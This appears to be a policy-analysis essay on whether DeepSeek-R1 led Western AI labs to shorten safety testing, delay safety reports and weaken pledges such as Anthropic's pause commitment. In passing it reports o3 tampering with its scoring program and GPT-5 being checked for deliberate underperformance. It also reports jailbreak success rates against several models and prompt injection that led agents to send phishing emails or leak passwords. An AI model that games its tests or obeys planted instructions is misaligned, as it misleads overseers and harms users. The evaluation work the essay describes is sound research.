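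There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the player's risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

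The researchers found no significant difference in how safely people played when the maximum was 90% and when it was 60%, though they had predicted safer play at 90%. They then looked for other patterns, and in their fullest analyses the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were further ahead chose more safely after a round in which both had played safe, but this result was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. Players seem to have reacted more reliably to what their rival did than to the size of the gap. If labs react similarly, DeepSeek's decision to publish a powerful model with only moderate safeguards may have mattered as much as how close it came to o1.

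### How well the model fits R1

The race model has a single finish line, which no lab reached in January 2025. OpenAI, DeepSeek and their competitors kept releasing models, and customers could use several at once. A lab that lost a month to testing could try to make up the time with its next release. It therefore had less to gain from cutting safety than it would in the model, unless it thought an early advantage would last. Amodei thought the US and its allies might be able to make a lead permanent, so some decision-makers may have felt they were in the model's kind of race even while they competed for customers from one release to the next.

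Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop the single winner. Their two firms earn profits continuously and can speed up or slow down at any time, and the risk of a disaster grows when the more advanced firm gets further ahead of safety research. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The outcome depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous it is to race:

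- if λ < (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace together;
- if λ > (1 − *g*)α, a safe pace is stable, and racing at all times is not;
- in between, both are stable.

With *g* at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. Both firms would do better there if both kept a safe pace, but neither can achieve that by slowing down alone. With λ at 0.9, for example, a leader that slows down while its rival races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. The outcome therefore depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

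Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a race between two firms. If they have too little trust that a rival would ever stop, they race until disaster strikes, even though both would rather stop together. Sacks thought it obvious that China would not accept the kind of rules Biden's order had imposed, and R1 gave that claim a larger audience. In the model, enough confidence in such a claim can keep a race going whether or not it is true.

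The two economists also reach a different conclusion about openness from Armstrong and colleagues. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hidden internal models make restraint harder because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices and responds. In the older model by Armstrong and colleagues, firms play only once and cannot respond at all, which is why knowledge of a rival's progress looks more dangerous there.

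Safety can also help a company sell its products. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers share the market in proportion to their speed, but customers may discover that a developer has skipped precautions and refuse to buy from it. If an unsafe developer works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, it gets 60% of the market instead of half. Leaving aside the cost of precautions, it loses that advantage once its chance of exposure exceeds one in six. A lab under pressure has less reason to cut safety work that customers want, such as OpenAI's work to reduce GPT-4's factual errors.

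Finally, Armstrong and colleagues never let a disaster be worse for a team than a hostile rival's victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, do. They find that two countries close to parity will race if they fear losing more than they fear a disaster, but that each may choose to pause if it thinks losing control of AI would be bad enough. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for such a pause. One can make the same change in the original model by giving a disaster a payoff of −*C* instead of 0. The leader's safety becomes

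$$s_{\text{leader}} = \min\left(1, \frac{(1 + C)\Delta}{e}\right)$$

With a lead of 0.2 and *e* at 0.8, safety rises from 0.25 to 0.5 if *C* is 1, and to 1 if *C* is 3. So news that shortens the perceived lead doesn't necessarily reduce safety if people also come to fear a disaster more.

### What to look for in the labs' conduct

If R1 affected labs as the race model suggests, they should have cut the precautions that take time, above all testing before release. In the race model, labs have no reason to stop withholding weights or hiding chains of thought, since neither causes delay. Earlier releases alone would not confirm this effect, because a lab can bring forward the release of a model it has already finished testing. Confirmation would require evidence of faster releases together with shorter or narrower tests, and of a clear change after January 2025 in labs that had already been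 hurrying.

The model also implies that OpenAI, as the leader, would cut safety more than the labs trying to catch up with it. When the estimated lead falls from 0.6 to 0.2 in the example, the leader's safety drops by 0.5. In the version by Emery-Xu and colleagues, as luck disappears, the follower's safety is always 1 − *e* times the leader's, so it drops by only 0.1. The experiment gives weak evidence of the opposite, that those who are behind take more risks.

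In the race model, safety depends only on the current perceived lead, so it should fall once when that lead shrinks and recover if the lead grows again. The lag of open-weight models changed little through 2026, which would imply a drop in safety in early 2025 followed by a plateau. If labs kept cutting their tests after that, they must have had other reasons.

The most direct evidence against the model would be a lab that tested as thoroughly as before even though its managers believed their lead had shrunk. Anthropic offers a different check, because Amodei publicly maintained that DeepSeek was on trend and still well behind. If he meant it, then under the model R1 should have done little to shorten Anthropic's tests.

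## Whether Western labs released sooner and tested less

On the evening of 27 January 2025, Sam Altman called R1 "an impressive model" in a post on X. He promised that OpenAI would "deliver much better models" and added, "we will pull up some releases". He did not name the releases or mention safety tests. Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025) shows the post dated 28 January, which it already was in Europe and Asia. Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* reports that he also said computing power matters more than ever, while Nvidia's investors had concluded the opposite that day.

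The post shows that R1 made Altman want to move faster, or at least to look as if he would. Finding out whether OpenAI did move faster requires comparing its releases with the plans it had announced before R1.

### Releases in the weeks after R1

OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini on 31 January, four days after the post. The Center for AI Safety described this as a response to R1, but OpenAI had announced the timing a month before R1 came out. VentureBeat reported that Altman said on 20 December 2024 that he expected o3-mini by the end of January and the full o3 "shortly after that". OpenAI gave outside safety researchers until 10 January to apply to test the two models. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman thanked those who had tested o3-mini and said that OpenAI had finalised a version and planned to ship it in "~a couple of weeks" (Windows Central, 2025).

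R1 therefore did not lead OpenAI to release o3-mini earlier than planned. It may have discouraged the company from missing its own deadline, but nobody outside OpenAI can check that.

The full o3 took longer than Altman had suggested, so if it was one of the releases he meant to bring forward, he did not do so. OpenAI (2025) published the model's system card on 16 April, 75 days after o3-mini came out and 117 days after the December announcement.

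Deep Research, OpenAI's agent that searches the web and writes reports, is a better candidate for a release hastened by R1. OpenAI launched it on 2 February, six days after Altman's post, and it was not in the timetable VentureBeat had reported in December. It also launched without a system card, which would fit a hurried release. But Deep Research ran on o3 and gave the public its first access to the full model. Launching it two days after o3-mini therefore also fits the December plan to follow o3-mini quickly with o3, so a link with R1 is plausible but unproven.

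OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, on 27 February. In the accompanying system card, OpenAI (2025) reported that extensive safety tests had found no significant increase in risk over existing models. METR had received an earlier version of the model only a week before the release. Without OpenAI's internal schedule from before R1's release on 20 January, one cannot tell whether R1 led OpenAI to release GPT-4.5 sooner or whether METR would have had only a week anyway.

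### Visible reasoning and open weights

R1 had a clearer effect on how much OpenAI showed users of its models' reasoning. When o3-mini came out, users still saw only a brief overview of its chain of thought. In a Reddit Q&A that day, Altman promised a more detailed version and credited R1 for the company's change of mind. OpenAI introduced it on 6 February, 17 days after R1's release.

OpenAI had known for months how persuasive visible reasoning could be. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown recalled in a post quoted by Mezha.Media (2025) that people who saw the live chain of thought before o1-preview's release usually had an "aha" moment. Developers also had reason to want it because the brief overviews made it hard to follow a model's logic and adjust their prompts, according to TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Google had shown users the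 reasoning steps of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking since December, but OpenAI did not follow until after R1. Given that timing and Altman's admission, OpenAI's decision to show more of its models' reasoning is the change that can be traced most firmly to DeepSeek.

Showing users summaries of the model's chain of thought weakened safety restraint very little. Brown said that users were still not seeing "the raw CoTs", so OpenAI could go on monitoring them. OpenAI also tested the summaries, and reported in the o3 system card that they scored 0.95 out of 1 for avoiding prohibited content on its standard set of harmful requests. OpenAI mainly gave up some protection against distillation.

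Altman also questioned OpenAI's secrecy in the Reddit session. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025), he says that OpenAI needs "a different open source strategy", though not everyone at the company agreed and it was not the highest priority. When a user asked whether DeepSeek had changed his plans, he replied that OpenAI would produce better models but "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years". The race model assumes that labs hold this kind of belief about their lead.

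Two months later, Altman announced that OpenAI would publish an open-weight language model, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2025) did not see this as a big reaction to DeepSeek and pointed to a commercial reason. Some customers need a model that can run in their own data centre, on a phone or in a car, and OpenAI's cloud-based models could not do this. Google already offered small open-weight Gemma models alongside its closed Gemini models. R1 probably influenced OpenAI's decision, given Altman's remark in January, but OpenAI might have made it anyway.

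OpenAI then delayed the release twice. In June 2025 Altman moved it from early summer to later in the summer. On 11 July he postponed it again so that OpenAI could run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He pointed out that the company could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, 197 days after R1.

Before the release, OpenAI's researchers simulated an attacker by fine-tuning the larger model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. They concluded that it still fell short of the company's "high" risk level. They also compared it with existing open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, and estimated that it added little risk.

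If R1 pushed OpenAI to publish weights, it led the company to give up the precaution of withholding them but spend more time on safety tests. The July delay came when Chinese developers were publishing strong open-weight models and OpenAI had commercial reasons to hurry. It is the best example from that year of a Western lab holding back a model for safety tests despite competition from DeepSeek. The delay did not hold up OpenAI's best product, because the open-weight models were less capable than GPT-5, which the company released two days after them.

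### The Financial Times report on testing

The most serious evidence that OpenAI tested less came from the Financial Times on 10 April 2025. Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, told the newspaper that they recently had "just days" to evaluate new models, down from several months. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, some had less than a week.

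JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), which reproduces a ZDNet article, quotes a tester who was working on o3 at the time: "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." People who had tested GPT-4 recalled finding some of its worrying capabilities only after two months. If dangers in later models were as hard to find, a week would often be too short. But testers had learned since 2022 what to look for, so each new model did not require all the same work.

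The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two further complaints from the sources. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune models for dangerous tasks, such as making biological weapons, to see how much harm a determined user could do with them, but it had published such results only for older models such as GPT-4o. The company also tested unfinished versions of its models, known as checkpoints, and then released later versions, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

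OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models and that it had saved time by automating tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI also said that there was no standard requirement for fine-tuning and that it followed best practice. Less than a week later, it published a new safety framework that no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. Steven Adler, the former safety researcher, complained about the change in Fortune (2025). OpenAI still ran such a test on gpt-oss that summer.

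The system card for o3 partly supports each side. METR tested o3 and its smaller companion, o4-mini, for 15 days, using earlier checkpoints. The US and British institutes also had early access, as did two private firms that tested for deception and hacking skills.

METR also found that o3 sometimes cheated on the tests. In 5 of 24 attempts at a task to make code run faster, o3 tampered with the program that measured its score. METR detected attempts at this kind of cheating in about 1% of all its trials. It did not think o3 posed a significant risk of catastrophe, but it warned that tests run only after training can give limited assurance.

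METR remarked that it had tested o3 in a fairly short time, and news outlets took this as confirmation of the Financial Times report. According to a 27 April clarification reproduced in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, METR had not meant to suggest it had less time for o3 than for o1. OpenAI released o1 before R1 and o3 after it. METR offers the closest comparison between the two models of any tester, and it did not report a cut in testing time.

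The sources did not clearly blame DeepSeek either. City AM and The Decoder name Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of. ZDNet is the exception, reporting that the sources blamed competition "especially" from open-weight models such as DeepSeek's. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), from Investing.com, mentions DeepSeek only as background. According to Windows Central, the tester who called the process reckless blamed growing demand for the technology.

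The comparison between GPT-4 and o3 also spans more than two years. OpenAI had reportedly rushed its tests of GPT-4o in the spring of 2024, although OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* states that more than 100 outside testers had access to versions of that model for several months. The Financial Times report is good evidence that some testers had much less time in April 2025 than testers had in 2022, but weak evidence that R1 was the reason, because much of the change may have come before January 2025.

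### Late and missing safety reports

Three releases in the spring of 2025 had no safety report on the day they came out. OpenAI and Google had promised the White House in 2023 that they would publish such reports for all significant new models, and had made similar promises in Seoul.

| Release | Date | Safety report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 February | Weeks later | Only subscribers paying $200 a month had access |
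| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March | Six pages, in mid-April | The release was "experimental" |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April | None | It was "not a frontier model" |

OpenAI explained the first of these when the newsletter Transformer asked. In Transformer's *How to think about DeepSeek*, the company says it tested the underlying model and whether web access made it riskier, but would wait to publish a full report until more people could use the product. On 7 February, five days after the launch, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it "remains committed to fulfilling the voluntary commitments" from earlier summits.

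OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 is easier to defend, because that model was an improvement on GPT-4o and less capable than o3. But it does not excuse the delay with Deep Research, which, as the newsletter Obsolete pointed out, OpenAI called a frontier model in its eventual report.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without publishing a safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, report that the company said on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, Google's head of product for Gemini said the report was delayed because the model was experimental, according to a timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. Google had nonetheless made the model free for anyone to use.

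Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the six-page document's information on safety tests "meager", Fortune reported. Google denied breaking any promise and said a fuller technical report would follow. In August a group of British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust. Google replied in Fortune (2025) that outsiders, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had tested Gemini 2.5. But it told Time that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the model's release on 25 March, so the institute could not have found problems before the public got access.

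Both companies said they had run their tests, and a late report does not prove otherwise. But outsiders cannot judge the tests without a report, and a company that must publish one on release day has a reason to finish testing first.

OpenAI had also been late before R1. It released GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish the system card until August, a longer delay than for Deep Research or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nolan and Kahn attribute the lapses of 2025 to growing rivalry between the big technology companies and to the change of government in Washington, and do not mention DeepSeek. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor they interviewed, thought companies felt more pressure than before to be fast and first. R1 may have added to that pressure, but Google's and OpenAI's explanations give no evidence that it did.

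### Meta, xAI and Anthropic

R1 threatened Meta more directly than it threatened OpenAI, because Meta's Llama models had been the best-known open-weight models in the West. Axios reported that R1's release had alarmed the company. Meta released its next generation, Llama 4, in April 2025, and Nolan and Kahn reported that critics found its safety report short and lacking in detail. Haste could explain the thin report, but so could other causes, and Meta did not say that DeepSeek had affected its tests.

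Even less is known about how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, responded. A later safety index reported by Axios found a "massive and widening gap" between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on one side and xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba on the other. xAI and Meta had safety frameworks but had not committed to monitoring safety. In the race model, the leader gives up more safety than its followers when its lead shrinks. That is hard to reconcile with the index, in which the companies nearest the front scored best on safety and the gap was widening. However, the index depends heavily on what companies disclose, so high scores may partly reflect good reporting.

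If Amodei believed what he wrote about DeepSeek being on trend, R1 should have affected Anthropic's testing less than any other lab's. Nolan and Kahn do not include Anthropic among the companies whose safety reporting had slipped. In early February it introduced a new defence against jailbreaks and offered a prize to anyone who could break it. METR also worked with the company on an evaluation of Claude 3.7, published in April. All this fits Amodei's stated view, but Anthropic has not published how long it tested each model, so outsiders could not detect a modest cut.

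Amodei did say that falling behind would be bad for safety. In the ChinaTalk interview, quoted by Transformer, he warned of a "racing dynamic" if the US was not ahead and hoped that export controls would "create a margin between us and China". He thought the controls were probably the best way to stay ahead while also guarding against the dangers of Anthropic's own systems. That goes further than his essay, which had not presented them as making caution easier. On this view, a lab whose lead is shrinking should try to extend it rather than test less.

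### Release dates and outside tests up to 2026

The table lists the release dates of OpenAI's major models to check whether launches became more frequent after R1. It leaves out small models, specialised models and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI did not consider a frontier model.

| Model | Release | Time since the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | – |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 14 months |
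| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 122 days |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 84 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 84 days |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 48 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 days |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 days |

Releases sped up most in 2024, before R1. The first interval between releases that includes R1's release was as long as the one before it. The next was much shorter, but it ended with a model that OpenAI had announced in December 2024 and released later than planned. The intervals then grew again, to about the length of those in the second half of 2024. Spring 2025 looks busier if every product is counted, since OpenAI also launched o3-mini, Deep Research and GPT-4.1 within 11 weeks. The releases are too few and too different in size to reveal a small effect of R1. A large and lasting effect should be visible, but the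 intervals don't show one.

The shortest interval in the table, less than a month between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, followed pressure from American companies. Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI after Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Fortune (2025) named Google and Anthropic as the competitors putting pressure on OpenAI, but reported that OpenAI said GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red. OpenAI had reached GPT-5.6 by late June 2026. If it skipped no numbers, it released a new version about every seven weeks in the first half of that year.

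Outside testers, however, got more time, at least during 2025. METR had one week with GPT-4.5 in February, spent 15 days on o3, and received GPT-5 four weeks before its August release. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that OpenAI had given outside testers much more access than usual. Her team could use software to search GPT-5's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming, and caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about whether the test results could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls this evaluation "a big step forward".

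Open-weight models were about as far behind the frontier in August 2025 as in January, so if competition was shortening tests, they should have stayed short. Instead, the time METR had with OpenAI's models quadrupled between February and August. OpenAI may have become more confident of its lead for reasons it kept private. It may also have responded to the criticism in April, or needed more help testing a more capable model. None of these explanations fits well with the claim that R1 caused a lasting drop in safety.

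Frequent releases also make the length of a single test harder to interpret. For GPT-5, METR assessed both the model itself and whether modest further development could become dangerous, which it thought very unlikely unless progress suddenly sped up. When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, METR mainly checked whether it was one of the low-risk improvements the GPT-5 assessment had already covered. A shorter test can be enough for a small improvement. The danger is that many small improvements add up to a large one, or that a company understates how large an improvement is.

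METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists the evaluations it has carried out in partnership with developers. Four took place before R1, between March 2023 and October 2024. At least eight took place in the 20 months after it, including those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. So OpenAI and Anthropic did not stop giving METR access as competition grew. But the list has no entry between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol seven months later, so METR's published evaluations did not cover every new version.

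## How safety commitments came to depend on competitors

Western labs changed their safety promises as well as their tests during these years. Some safety frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets a company do less on safety if its rivals do less. Anthropic wrote the first such clause sixteen months before R1's release.

### Clauses that came before R1

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first framework of this kind from an AI company. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it did not have adequate safeguards for the next level of capability, but it made an exception for an "extreme emergency". For example, Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions if "a clearly bad actor is scaling in so reckless a manner" that it would probably soon cause a global catastrophe, and if AI would help to stop it. Williams and Freund quote this example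 in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI.

The second version, in October 2024, no longer required a bad actor or an emergency. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of its capability thresholds without "equivalent" measures. Anthropic would also argue to the US government for regulating the risk. An ordinary competitor could trigger this clause. R1 cannot have prompted it, because Anthropic adopted it 97 days before R1 came out.

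Anthropic put the exception in a footnote, and in May 2025 the opening of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that all the promises had been conditional in principle, although many readers took them as binding.

After R1's release, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025, called ASL-3, aimed mainly at people with modest resources who want to make chemical or biological weapons. The same month, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic justified this change with its analysis of the likely threats and did not mention competitors.

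Google DeepMind published its own version of the idea on 4 February 2025, two weeks after R1. It presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because society would gain little if only one company adopted them. It warned that its own adoption might depend on what other developers did. Two weeks is a short time to draft such a policy, and the promise made in Seoul to publish frameworks before the Paris summit explains the date better than R1 does.

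### OpenAI's clause of April 2025

OpenAI added its clause on 15 April 2025, 85 days after R1. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It set itself four conditions. OpenAI must

1. rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed;
2. publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment;
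3. judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
4. keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The full text, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), limits the trigger to rival systems with "High or Critical capability" in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. In biology, a model counts as High if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools they had in 2021. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The trigger also covers systems that a rival has developed but not released.

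Outsiders can easily check the second condition. The fourth is easy to meet when the rival has hardly any safeguards, since almost any safeguards would be more protective. The third condition is therefore the main constraint, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has been met. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

OpenAI wrote of "a growing number of labs producing frontier AI models" and of continual proliferation, without naming a competitor. That description fits DeepSeek, but also xAI and others. A month earlier, Lehane had told the White House that DeepSeek showed America's lead was narrowing. OpenAI may well have had R1 in mind when it wrote the clause, though the evidence is circumstantial.

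### Whether R1 would have met the trigger

If the clause had been in force in January 2025, OpenAI could have used it only if R1 was a high-risk system that lacked comparable safeguards.

R1 was almost certainly not dangerous enough to trigger OpenAI's clause. When OpenAI published the clause, it reported that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. R1 had not quite matched o1, so it was very unlikely to be more dangerous than all of OpenAI's models. Amodei similarly said in his ChinaTalk interview that he did not think DeepSeek's models were dangerous yet, but that later ones might be.

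R1's safeguards were weak. Researchers at Cisco, working with the University of Pennsylvania, published a test on 31 January 2025. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts covering areas such as cybercrime and misinformation, and used an automated method to get around the model's refusals. R1 complied with every request. They compared this result with those of five Western models.

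| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% |
| o1-preview | 26% |

With only 50 requests, an attack that succeeded every time could have a true success rate anywhere above about 94%. The test therefore cannot distinguish R1 from Llama, though it clearly distinguishes R1 from o1-preview, the model people most often compared it to. GPT-4o's result is fairly close to R1's, which fits DeepSeek's own judgement that the two were about equally safe.

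Anthropic ran a narrower test, which asked models for bioweapons-related information that is hard to find through a search engine or in a textbook. Amodei said on ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's model had done worse than basically any other model Anthropic had tested and had no blocks against producing such information. He did not say which DeepSeek model he meant or give any figures, and he was describing a competitor's product.

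The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute, published the most detailed comparison on 30 September 2025. It examined the original R1, its May update R1-0528, and the later V3.1. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also planted hostile instructions in material that simulated agents read. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow the instructions, for example by sending phishing emails or handing over a user's passwords.

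The choice of models in the CAISI study cannot explain a gap as wide as 94% to 8%, and Cisco had found much the same weakness eight months earlier. Still, a neutral tester might have chosen other comparisons. The Trump administration had told CAISI to assess Chinese AI, and the American models in the study included GPT-5, which was newer than R1-0528.

R1's safeguards were far weaker than o1's but close to those of Llama 3.1, another open-weight model. When attacked, GPT-4o refused only slightly more often than R1, but OpenAI could monitor its users and close their accounts. R1 probably met the trigger's condition on safeguards, but it was not a high-risk system, so it gave OpenAI no grounds for lowering its own safeguards.

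### The marginal-risk argument and its limits

Competitor clauses rest on the idea that a developer should answer for the risk it adds to the world:

$$\text{marginal risk} = R(\text{existing models} + \text{new model}) - R(\text{existing models})$$

Suppose attackers using a rival's open-weight model would cause ten serious incidents a year. Releasing a second model, equally capable and unprotected, might raise the total to 10.5, because most people who want such a tool already have one. Perfect safeguards on the second model would then prevent only half an incident a year, compared with ten if it were the only such model. Its developer could reasonably ask whether that was worth a delay of several months.

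OpenAI used this argument to justify releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, but only after running extra safety tests, so a developer can make the argument without rushing a release.

The example works because an attacker would mostly use the second model in place of the first. No such substitution happens when a model causes harm by itself. If two labs each run a system with an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance of at least one escape is 1.99%, so the second lab adds almost its full 1% even though the first already poses the same risk. The marginal risk argument is therefore much stronger for jailbreaks than for loss of control.

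Even for misuse, the argument holds only if the existing model is about as capable as the new one. R1 could stand in for o1 in many tasks, but not for a model several months more advanced. The argument is therefore least useful to the leading companies, at least when they compare themselves with developers behind them.

Small increases in risk also add up. If eight developers in turn release models that each raise the overall risk by 10%, the overall risk more than doubles, yet each developer can truthfully say that it added little. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival in question rules out matching the least careful developer, but still allows OpenAI to move closer to that developer's standards.

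The company that calculates a model's marginal risk usually wants to release that model. Williams and Freund warn that a lab with both a pause commitment and an escape clause has an incentive to argue that its marginal risk is small even when it isn't.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

On 24 February 2026, 400 days after R1's release, Anthropic replaced its safety framework with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new version separated what Anthropic planned to do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards in its own plan, while most of the stronger measures for future models, such as security good enough to stop hackers working for a government, became recommendations for the industry. Anthropic hoped to advance these, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It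 also dropped its general promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party does badly by acting alone even though all would gain by acting together. It argued that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace of development. The one that paused falls behind and can no longer do safety research on the best models or influence how others use them, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

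Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it had not made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on where competitors stand. Anthropic set them out in an appendix:

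| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | No competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Competitors are careful | Every competitor at or near that level can make such an argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
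| A competitor has a better safeguard | Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. In February, Anthropic defined it as the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In April, it gave two alternatives. A model would qualify if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research had plausibly doubled the overall rate of progress.

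The appendix leaves out the most likely case, in which several developers are close together and at least one of them is careless. The promise in the first row does not apply if even one rival is just behind Anthropic, and the promise in the second does not apply if that rival also has weak safeguards. The rival could be Chinese or American. Anthropic partly filled the gap in April, when it wrote in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too. This addition, which Anthropic described as a clarification, is much weaker than a promise to pause.

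Anthropic did not blame Chinese developers in either the February policy or the announcement. The policy does not name any competitor. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) mentioned OpenAI and Google DeepMind only as companies that had followed its example by adopting similar frameworks, and it did not mention China or DeepSeek. Kaplan did not say in the quoted remark which competitors he meant, and Anthropic's closest competitors at the time were American.

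Anthropic also gave reasons that had little to do with competitors. It could no longer tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could not confidently say they were safe, but the results did not prove they were dangerous. Some safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to build. Governments had moved slowly, and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

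The timing supports this part of the explanation. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out. Under the old policy, if a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 removed the threshold. Anthropic was therefore close to having to meet a demanding commitment, and would have been even if DeepSeek had never existed.

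R1 could have contributed indirectly, by making politicians more concerned about competitiveness or executives less hopeful that others would slow down. But Anthropic had a competitor clause before R1, kept strengthening its safeguards in the year after R1's release, and did not cite R1 when it dropped the pledge.

### The case for and against the change

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They compared three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, but by its own account it would then have lost its influence. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have given it an incentive to understate risk. Or it could admit that it was unlikely to pause alone and offer something else. They preferred the third option because they thought honesty about constraints was better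 than a commitment the company would not follow.

Anthropic instead offered mostly information. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report on its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks, including its reasons for going ahead. If those reasons rely heavily on marginal risk, Anthropic must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must then approve the report. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk.

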